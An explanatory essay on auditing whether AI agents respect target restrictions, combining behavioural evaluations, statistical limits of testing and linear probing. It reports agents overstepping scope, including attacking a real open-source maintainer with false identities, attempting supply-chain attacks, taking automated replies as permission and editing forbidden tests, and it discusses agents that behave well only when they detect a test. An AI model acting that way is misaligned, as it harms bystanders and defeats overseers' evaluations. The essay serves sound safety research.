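# Interpretability audits and behavioural tests of AI target restrictions

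## What is a target restriction, and what would it mean for a model to encode one?

A target restriction is a rule under which an AI system may use a harmful capability only against permitted targets. The clearest cases come from computer security, where large language models (LLMs, programs trained to continue text) now run as agents. An agent is software that receives a goal and some tools, chooses a step, carries it out and reads the result before choosing the next. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a defensive agent that monitors system logs and network traffic for signs of a break-in, such as failed logins. When it finds them, an LLM chooses how to respond. It can add firewall rules, end suspicious processes, replace credentials, isolate a compromised machine or set up decoys. If the network's owner also let such an agent disable the attacker's own machines, a rule against disabling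 any others would be a target restriction.

Nothing in a capability enforces a target restriction. The commands that take an attacker's server offline work just as well on a hospital's. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders better access to AI than attackers have, lists offensive and defensive uses side by side in a table. The paired uses mostly require the same skills, as with reconnaissance against a victim and threat intelligence, or writing malware and writing security tools. Removing the capability would therefore remove its defensive uses too. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the same overlap and concludes that having a model simply refuse certain topics is too crude.

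The owner can restrict the agent from outside the model, for instance with a firewall that lets it reach only certain addresses. When such controls are complete, what happens inside the model hardly matters, but they rarely are. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes the set P of actions that the platform permits from the set D that the agent's instructions assign to it. P is nearly always larger than D, because organisations grant permissions by role and change them slowly, while assignments change by the hour. When an action is in P but outside D, only the agent's decision procedure, the computation inside the model that turns its inputs into an action, can prevent the harm.

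Capability and restraint vary separately. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, built 30 hacking tasks that an agent can finish only by crossing a stated boundary, and ran each task with and without the boundary. Across eight models, the success rate without a boundary ranged from 12.2% to 81.1%, and the share of bounded runs in which the model stayed inside ranged from 34.4% to 86.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 10 percentage points more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 without a boundary, and stayed inside the boundary 35.6 points more often. The violation rates are higher than ordinary work should produce, because these tasks offer no legitimate way to succeed. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls tendencies such as restraint "propensities" and argues for measuring them in their own right.

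Developers already treat staying within such restrictions as a condition of release. OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October 2026, partly because the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, in Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*.

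### A definition

Let a situation s be everything the model has before it when it picks its next action: instructions, conversation so far, tool outputs. Each target t in that situation has a target status, permitted or prohibited. A model satisfies a target restriction with bound ε if, for every situation s and every target t that is prohibited in s,

Pr(harmful action against t, given s) ≤ ε.

The definition uses a probability because an LLM samples its output, and the same situation can produce different actions on different runs.

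Most of the difficulty comes from the words "for every". A model that always attacks in one situation out of a million and never in the rest has an average violation rate of one in a million, but it fails the definition for any ε below 1. The violation rate of Caldwell and colleagues, the share of runs with at least one forbidden tool call, is useful, but it is also an average, not a bound that holds in every situation. The bound also has to be much tighter than it first looks, because an agent makes many decisions in a task. If ε is 0.0001 for each decision and the chances are independent, a task of 1,000 decisions can include a violation about 9.5% of the time.

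Caldwell and colleagues score a tool call that crosses the boundary as a violation even if the target machine returns an error, and they do not score private reasoning that leads to no call. The same convention suits the definition here. An attempt counts as an action because the definition concerns the model, not whether its call succeeds.

An agent that never does anything satisfies the definition, so a low rate of harm is evidence of a restriction only if the model uses the capability when the target is permitted. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models harmful requests together with tools for carrying them out. Command R 7B, a small model from Cohere, made unsafe tool calls on only 11% of the requests, among the best results. But it called a tool on only 11% of them in total, and every call was unsafe.

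### Lists, properties and authorizations

The simplest restriction is a list. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports tests in which each simulated exercise describes one target as in scope, and outsiders, such as the maintainers of open-source software, are out of scope. Even a list needs some interpretation, because one machine can have several names and a web address can redirect to another owner's server.

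An owner may instead restrict the agent to attacking machines with a certain property, such as being "hostile". The agent then has to infer from evidence whether a machine is a target, and that evidence can be misleading. For example, a hospital server that an intruder has taken over sends hostile traffic but still belongs to the hospital.

When a restriction is based on authorization, whether a machine is a permitted target depends on what someone with the authority to grant permission has allowed, so two technically identical machines can differ in status. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) represents each task by an "authorization contract" that specifies the instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions the user did not authorize. The test environment deliberately leaves those actions possible, because an agent that is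 able to delete a file may not have permission to do so. Agents went beyond their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Having the models reason for longer made almost no difference (19.1% against 19.3%), so too little reasoning does not appear to be the main cause.

A model can get a restriction from training, which builds it into the weights (the numbers that fix the model's computations), or from its context (the text in front of it). In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) compared the two when the software around an agent compacts a long history by replacing older text with a short summary. While the rules were still in the context, none of seven models broke any. After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, and by 6 points for norms that training already supports, such as not reading out a secret key.

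A model's weights can't contain every target restriction. Training may give the model a general habit of respecting scope, but it can only learn from context which machines belong to the current attacker. An audit therefore has to find a mechanism that reads the current rule and applies it to the current target.

### The inside of a model

An LLM reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and updates the list in a series of steps called layers. In every layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens and a small neural network processes the result. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for the token at position t in layer l as

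h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + attention + network.

The list h(l, t) is an activation. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the model predicts the next token entirely from the last layer's activation at the last token. Target status can therefore affect what the agent does next only if the model brings it, or something computed from it, into that activation.

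An activation consists of thousands of numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some properties of the text correspond roughly to directions in this space, and the further a point lies along a direction, the more strongly the property is present. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from activations. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run and checks whether the action changes. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to split activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that single components have a meaning people can understand. A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular computation.

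All of these methods need white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations. A behavioural test needs only black-box access, because the tester sends inputs and judges the model by its outputs and actions alone.

### Four agents with the same test results

Imagine four versions of the defensive agent. Each receives the task of disabling relay-7, the attacker's server, and each can consult a record of the machines that the owner has authorized it to attack. For any machine that stands in the way of the task, let A mean that the record authorizes an attack on it, N that its name matches the name in the task, T that the agent takes the situation for a test, and X that some rare condition holds, for example that the machine's clock shows one particular date. The agents follow these rules:

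- The authorization checker attacks if A.
- The name matcher attacks if N.
- The test-aware agent attacks if A, or if not T.
- The exception agent attacks if A, or if X.

Now suppose that in all the tests the machine with the matching name is also the authorized one, the agents take every test for a test, and the rare date never comes up. Then N equals A, T is true and X is false, and all four rules reduce to "attack if A". A million such tests would not separate them. Real use does:

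| Machine | Authorization checker | Name matcher | Test-aware agent | Exception agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's relay-7, in a test | attacks | attacks | attacks | attacks |
| Bystander's machine with another name, in a test | spares | spares | spares | spares |
| Hospital's machine that is also called relay-7, in real use | spares | attacks | attacks | spares |
| Bystander's machine with another name, in real use | spares | spares | attacks | spares |
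| Bystander's machine with another name, in real use, on the rare date | spares | spares | attacks | attacks |

The name matcher relies on a proxy, a feature that coincides with target status in tests but may not elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes such cases, in which agents keep their skills in a new environment but use them for the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) illustrates the problem with a small game in which agents collect apples, and also shields against monsters. Monsters are almost always around in the first 25 steps, so an agent trained only on those steps does well whether it has learned "prefer shields while there are monsters" or just "prefer shields". Later the monsters are often gone, but the agent keeps collecting shields. Agents trained on longer games, some without monsters, learned the intended goal. This fix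 worked because someone could see which two things had always occurred together.

### Five conditions for encoding a restriction

What would the authorization checker need inside it to deserve its name? The following list is a framework devised here, not an established standard.

1. Recognition: the model's activations carry the target status.
2. Control: that recognition decides whether the model acts, in every situation.
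3. Coverage: it does so for every route by which the model could harm the target.
4. Tracking: what the model recognises is the intended property and not a proxy.
5. Persistence: all of this still holds late in a long task.

The nearest precedents for the five conditions come from work on whether LLMs have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein say a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model. They build partly on the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who requires that an activation pattern carry information about a property, that the model use that information, and that the pattern be able to misrepresent the property. Recognition corresponds to accuracy, and control corresponds to use. Coverage has no direct counterpart in either list, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave stability over time as an open question, but a restriction on a working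 agent needs both. Like their criteria, the five conditions can be met to varying degrees.

The first two lead back to the definition. For a prohibited target in a given situation,

Pr(harm) ≤ Pr(no recognition) + Pr(harm, given recognition).

Recognition keeps the first term small and control the second. The test-aware agent and the exception agent may recognise target status perfectly well. They fail on control, because outside tests, or on the rare date, the second term jumps to 1. Something milder of this kind occurs in real models. Zhao and colleagues studied three small open models and found that harmfulness and refusal lie along different directions. When a model went on to accept a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request still mostly resembled those for harmful requests it refused. Recognition was there and the refusal did not follow. (The property in question was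 general harmfulness, which is simpler than whether this machine is one the owner has authorized.)

Coverage often fails. Gupta and colleagues posed the same harmful requests in plain chat and with tools available. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52%, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. A model can also refuse in writing while making a harmful tool call. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a leading model that replied that it must follow data protection rules and, in the same turn, queried clinical data and exported a document with forbidden settings. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of harmful tool calls came with a genuine written refusal. So a mechanism that controls what a model writes may have little effect on the actions it takes.

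An agent can also harm a restricted target indirectly. Kanchi had two agents work on a shared queue of security incidents, one incident each. Two safeguards blocked every attempt by one agent to delay the other by tampering with the other's incident. But an agent could also exaggerate the severity of its own incident to take the slot that both needed, and neither safeguard detected this. Similarly, the cyber agent can shut down the router in front of the hospital's server without touching the server itself.

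The most direct evidence on tracking comes from refusals. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams sent to three LLMs while defending live systems in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. They also refused requests more often when the students stated that the work was authorized (21.8% against 11.6%). The models date from 2024, and a model has some reason not to rely on a claim of authorization that anyone could type. Still, higher refusal rates for requests that resemble attack language are not evidence that a model checks authorization.

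Good behaviour by newer models can leave the same doubt. In another of Kanchi's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered with the other agent's work in 100 episodes, whereas older models did so in nine out of ten. But the newer models' reasons were mostly about harm, not about whose work it was. A model that avoids harm will often avoid unauthorized actions too, but it may still take one that looks harmless.

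A restriction can fail to persist because the model no longer receives the rule, rather than because its decision procedure is at fault. GLM-5.1 violated a rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary that omitted the rule, and in none when the rule was put back into the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly reports that restoring missing constraints reduced loss of control from 62% to 0%.

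The other kind of failure is more worrying for an audit, because the rule can still be read even when the model has stopped following it. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models rules in the second turn of a conversation and added long tool descriptions to the context. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of runs at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included a required reference number every time. Gemma 4 31B's compliance hardly fell. The rules concerned only formatting, and it is untested whether bans on attacking someone fade at the same rate. But a target restriction is a prohibition, the type of rule that faded, and an audit at turn 5 would have missed most of the decline.

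### Is a restriction anything more than a disposition?

Some philosophers would call the whole list unnecessary. Robert Stalnaker defended a view that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls narrow dispositionalism. On this view, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, regardless of the internal mechanisms involved. By the same reasoning, a model that would not attack a prohibited target in any situation has the restriction, and there is no further question of whether it encodes one.

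This seems right as an account of what a restriction is, and the definition above already reflects it, since it mentions situations and actions but not activations. But nobody observes a whole disposition. The four agents have different dispositions but the same test results, and the people who must decide whether to deploy an agent have only those results. They need a reason to expect one column of the table rather than another in untested cases, and the mechanism can provide one. If an agent attacks because of the machine's name, and the authorization record has no influence, they can foresee trouble with the hospital's relay-7 before any test includes it.

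One can accept this without taking a position on the nature of mind. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the rival view, representationalism, which holds that mental states require internal representations with the right functional roles. It also notes that researchers have complete access to the internals of LLMs. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that many accounts of belief require no internal representation. They still look inside LLMs because behavioural evidence is limited and internal access is good.

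One weakness of the reply is that researchers also observe mechanisms on particular inputs, and a circuit that drives behaviour in a hundred examined cases may have no influence in the next. Looking inside the model helps only if the finding limits what the model can do in other cases, or at least indicates which cases to test. Behavioural experiments can also separate rival explanations if they vary the right factor. Kanchi changed only how the software presented an action, keeping permissions and the task fixed. Under competition and with the payoff stated, Claude Sonnet 4.5 committed violations in 0 of 52 episodes when the menu omitted the action and in 52 of 52 when the menu included it. Even so, Kanchi does not claim to have identified the model's internal decision mechanism. A tester who suspects the name matcher can run the same kind of experiment by giving a bystander's machine the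 attacker's name. To test for the exception agent this way, the tester would first have to think of the date.

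## What can tests of behaviour establish about a target restriction?

A behavioural test measures whether an agent attacks a target it should leave alone, which is the outcome people care about. The tester needs no theory of what happens inside the model. Failures are especially informative, because a single attack on a prohibited machine shows that the chance of such attacks isn't zero, while a clean record is harder to interpret.

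### The rule of three

Suppose a tester runs n independent trials, and the model has the same probability p of a violation in each. The probability that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make a clean record very unlikely, so the tester can reject, at 95% confidence, every p that gives a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest p that survives satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

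Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a test of n trials finds no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 violations in a million decisions. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes 30,000 clean trials. The 100 clean episodes from Kanchi's two newer Claude models are compatible with a rate as high as 3%.

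The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but testers often run the same scenario several times. If each scenario has m runs and the results within a scenario have correlation ρ, then n runs give only about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. For 500 clean runs, with five runs in each of 100 scenarios, the upper bound is 0.6% if the runs are independent, but 3% if the scenario completely determines the result. A clean record gives no way to estimate ρ, because every run has the same result.

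The rule also assumes that deployment resembles the tests, and Kanchi's menu experiment shows that this assumption can fail badly. Besides the menu, Kanchi varied whether the two agents competed for reward and whether the software stated the payoff of interfering with the other agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never interfered in the four combinations where the menu didn't list the action. With 208 episodes, that gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the rate of interference. It also interfered in 0 of 52 episodes when the menu listed the action but there was neither competition nor a stated payoff. Yet it interfered every time when the action was listed, the agents competed and the payoff was stated. A tester who had tried only the first five of these combinations, out of eight in total, could have missed the problem.

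### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some agents in a routine evaluation had targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity.

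In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs and Sol in 1 of 35. The other five models did not overstep in any of their 44 combined runs, which is compatible with an average rate of about 7%. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI (2026) adds in its own report that Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public.

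The instructions also complicate the finding. They named the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. A model might respect every limit it recognises and still assume that anything not excluded is allowed. In terms of the five conditions, that model would have failed to recognise the target's status but could still be able to control its actions. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe wrongly that the task could not be solved within scope.

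The finding holds despite both problems. AISI could not authorize an attack on someone else's project, so any restriction based on authorization would prohibit targeting the maintainer, regardless of what the instructions left out. AISI also reports that agents overstepped in some runs even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

The software developer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled classifiers. This is a fair criticism of the set-up, but classifiers are outside the model, so a tester has to test the model without them to learn whether the model itself has a restriction.

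### What happens when the scope is clear?

AISI then built a simulated version of the situation. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, the agent works on a difficult hacking exercise with a stated target. Earlier attempts have failed, and the internet appears to be open by accident. Another LLM writes the output of every command, so nothing reaches a real system. The testers generated 100 scenarios and ran each five times, again without classifiers.

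A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target depends on. Pre-release GPT-6 Astra attempted to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). GPT-5.5 never did so, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. The true rates could be higher, because some runs ran out of budget while the agent was still preparing an attack.

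To measure the effect of unclear scope, AISI took the 10 scenarios in which Astra had overstepped most often in early testing and added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 (8%). Unclear wording therefore accounts for most of the attempts in these scenarios, but in the remaining four runs Astra broke an explicit rule. The 8% rate is not an estimate for ordinary use, because AISI chose scenarios in which Astra had often overstepped.

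Astra's requests for permission are also relevant to a restriction based on authorization. In 82% of runs on the same 10 scenarios, it asked its operator to approve a specific action. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to continue using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. So an agent can ask for authorization and still accept a reply that doesn't grant it.

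Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, re-examined the July incident. They took the summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code and added facts indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it about the maintainer. When asked, it usually answered, after about four added facts, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. In the simulation, it still attacked in every run they observed with 16 added facts. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

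This experiment shows more than a count of violations would, because it compares what a model can report about a target with what it does to the target. But the comparison is indirect, because a model that answers a question correctly may not compute the same thing while working on a task. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that scope rules normally appear in the instructions, not in a summary of past work.

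Behavioural evidence can be enough to stop a release. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not stay within scope reliably enough. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report from Punto Informatico, gives a different reason, that safeguards might not be sufficient for future models.

### The same score for different reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran the simulated test on eight models. They read each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to find out why it stopped when it didn't complete an attack.

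| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
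| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a perfect score of zero. But GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to, such as being unable to create an account. Its score is partly due to limited skill, and a more skilful model with the same inclinations might score worse. Models' skill is increasing quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

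The reasons a model states are also behaviour. It may write that an attack is out of scope when something else made it stop. Järviniemi and colleagues describe these results as only indicative.

### Authorization benchmarks can disagree

*ScopeBench* and the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues measure how often agents exceed their authorization across many tasks. Other tests create one particular temptation to do so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses very difficult hacking problems, each with a legitimate target. OpenAI also hid the answer in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden service in 55.4% of runs, while Astra did so in none.

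This is the opposite of AISI's ranking, in which Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. Both tests ran without cyber safeguards and offered a shortcut when the proper route was hard. Among other differences, the target was a service next to the exercise in one test and an open-source project on the internet in the other. A general rule to "attack only what is authorized" should apply to both. Astra's results suggest that whatever restrains it in OpenAI's test doesn't extend reliably to AISI's. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero in its test does not establish that the model would respect every authorization boundary.

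In another of OpenAI's tests, an agent doing office work runs into a barrier such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after finishing Astra's training, so the improvement can't come from practice on the test. Astra's rate is still high for a model that scored zero on the hidden answers.

Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, tested how agents respond to a false claim of authorization. Each of seven programming tasks contains a real bug and a test that no correct repair can pass. The instructions forbid changing the test, but in some runs a forged message then claims that someone has authorized the change. Claude Fable 5.1 never edited the test in 81 valid runs across all conditions, and typically rejected the forged message because its source couldn't override the standing rule. GPT-5.6 Sol edited the test only after the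 forged message, in 2 of 7 runs with a full set of editing tools and in 0 of 7 with more cumbersome ones.

Zhang links this difference to how easy the edit is to make, but seven runs are too few to tell whether this is right. A model with a violation rate of 2 in 7 would still produce seven clean runs about 9% of the time. The test's design is more valuable than the count because it distinguishes a claim of authorization from actual authorization, which many tests don't do.

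### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias a test in either direction. If the model thinks the people and machines it might attack are simulated, it may attack more freely than in real use. It may attack less if it thinks someone is checking whether it behaves well.

Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning correctly described the results of its commands as fabricated in 89% of runs. It may therefore have carried out some of its attacks because it believed nobody could be hurt. But *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* reports cases in which the model attacked a target after describing it as probably real. The instructions also placed those targets out of scope whether or not they were simulated.

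The newer Claude models have the second problem. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs. Its successors raised it much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0% for Opus 5.5 because of better alignment or better recognition of tests. The 2% may also understate how often Mythos 5 could recognise a test, because when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified an alignment purpose in 45% of cases.

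Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results are in OpenAI's system card, also found high rates of evaluation awareness. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. All these awareness rates are based on what a model writes down, so they would not include unwritten recognition.

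One response is to make tests more like ordinary use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept the earlier conversation in each, and had a new model produce the final turn. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, far below Apollo's figures but well above the 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

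That is some of the better evidence that Astra's improvement on ordinary work is real. It is much weaker evidence about a target restriction, because office coding tasks rarely give an agent both the means and a reason to attack a stranger's machine. Researchers can also try to suppress evaluation awareness by changing a model's activations, but the test is then no longer purely behavioural.

### More tests of the same kind

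Larger samples do not solve the problem of the four agents. Suppose a tester wants to compare the authorization checker (C) with the name matcher (M) after seeing test results R. Bayes' theorem gives

P(C | R) / P(M | R) = [P(C) / P(M)] × [P(R | C) / P(R | M)].

In tests where the matching name always belongs to the authorized machine, both agents pass with probability 1. The last factor is therefore 1 however many tests there are, and the tester's relative confidence in the two explanations does not change. The same holds for the test-aware agent and the exception agent in the earlier example. A clean record does make it less likely that the agent is one that would have failed, such as one that attacks everything. It can therefore raise confidence in good behaviour overall without changing the tester's relative confidence in these four explanations.

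Only a test in which the agents would act differently can tell them apart. Something close to such a test has already happened by accident. OpenAI reports that the security company Irregular told models they had no internet access, although a configuration error had left them connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. A name matcher might have done this for the same reason it would attack the hospital's relay-7, but an authorization checker might have made the same mistake, since the model had good reason to think that any site it could reach was part of the exercise. A proper test would keep the matching name and also give the agent clear evidence that the machine belongs to someone else.

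The exception agent is harder to catch. If its rare condition occurs in a fraction q of test cases, the tester needs about 3/q cases for a 95% chance of encountering it. A condition that occurs once in a million cases therefore requires about three million tests. If the test generator never produces the condition, no number of tests will reveal the exception.

Catching the test-aware agent requires a test that it doesn't recognise. If each test independently has a 1% chance of being mistaken for real use, about 300 tests give a 95% chance that at least one is. But tests built with the same tools tend to share the same flaws, so an agent that recognises one may recognise them all. Monitoring the agent in real use avoids this problem, but any violation it detects is an attack on an actual target.

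## Can a probe show that a model recognises which targets are permitted?

Behavioural tests can't distinguish the authorization checker from the name matcher as long as the authorized machine always has the matching name. A probe may help because it tests whether the agent's activations carry the target's status, whatever the agent then does. Carrying that status is recognition, the first of the five conditions. The research non-profit FAR.AI makes the general case for such methods in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), arguing that a monitor that reads only a model's outputs has no access to knowledge the model holds but does not express.

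### How a linear probe works

A researcher begins by writing several hundred situations in which the defensive agent has to deal with a machine. The researcher labels each situation y = 1 if the machine is a permitted target and y = 0 if it is prohibited, then runs the model on every situation and saves the activation h at one layer and one token, for instance the last token before the agent writes its command.

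The next step is to fit the probe, which turns each activation into a probability that the target is permitted:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of the products. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model itself, to minimise

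−Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)],

which penalises confident wrong answers most heavily. The result is a direction w in activation space that separates permitted from prohibited targets as well as possible.

Finally, the researcher tests the probe on new cases. This step is essential because a linear probe on activations of d numbers can fit almost any labelling of up to d + 1 cases, including a random one. If each activation has 5,000 numbers and there are 1,000 training cases, perfect accuracy on the training cases is no evidence that the model recognises which targets are permitted.

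Many studies report a probe's AUROC instead of its accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Crossing authorization with the name

If a probe succeeds on new cases, something in the activations separates permitted targets from forbidden ones, but it might not be authorization. If the authorized machine always has the matching name, the probe could be detecting the name instead. The researcher can check this with a two-by-two design that includes every combination of authorization and name.

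Suppose the researcher trains a probe only on cases where the two agree, and then gets these invented accuracies on new cases:

| | Name matches | Name differs |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 98% | 60% |
| Not authorized | 20% | 98% |

The probe is right in 98% of cases where name and authorization agree, but in only 40% of cases where they conflict (the average of 60% and 20%). The name and the authorization give opposite answers in a conflict case, so the probe followed the name 60% of the time. A test set with few conflicts would hide this reliance on the name. If conflicts made up 5% of the cases, overall accuracy would still be 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%.

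Each of the two conflict cells also matters on its own. The hospital's relay-7 belongs in the lower left cell, where the probe classifies 80% of machines as permitted.

This result reflects how the probe was trained more than what the model represents. The activations may carry both the name and authorization, but the name predicted the label just as well as authorization did in the training cases. To test whether the activations also carry authorization, the researcher has to retrain the probe with all four combinations of the two properties equally common, so that the name no longer predicts the label. If accuracy then reaches 95% for every combination, the probe can't be relying on the name. If it stays near 50%, a linear probe can't find authorization at that layer, though the model might still store it elsewhere or in a form that no single direction captures.

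The probe might also respond to other cues, such as the word "authorized" appearing anywhere in the record, whichever machine it refers to. To rule this out, the researcher can list two machines, only one of them authorized, and swap which one it is in half the cases, so that the words stay the same and only the assignment changes. But each further yes-or-no cue doubles the number of combinations, and three cues need 16 cells. The researcher also has to think of the cue first, just as a tester has to think of the rare date.

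### Control tasks and selectivity

A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their real task was to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. Since a random tag has nothing to do with grammar, a probe can learn it only by memorising the word. They then defined

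selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, giving it a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0 points. A probe with a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network probe could have memorised most of its answers. Selectivity also affects which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

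A similar control for target status would give each machine in the data a random but fixed label. If the probe learns these labels as well as the real ones, it may only have memorised which machines were on the list.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so memorisation is the best strategy. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, based on how compactly one can transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations.

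A more serious problem for target restrictions is that a probe could have high selectivity without detecting authorization. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property. But a probe that reads the matching name can work without memorising anything, so it could do badly on random labels and still have high selectivity.

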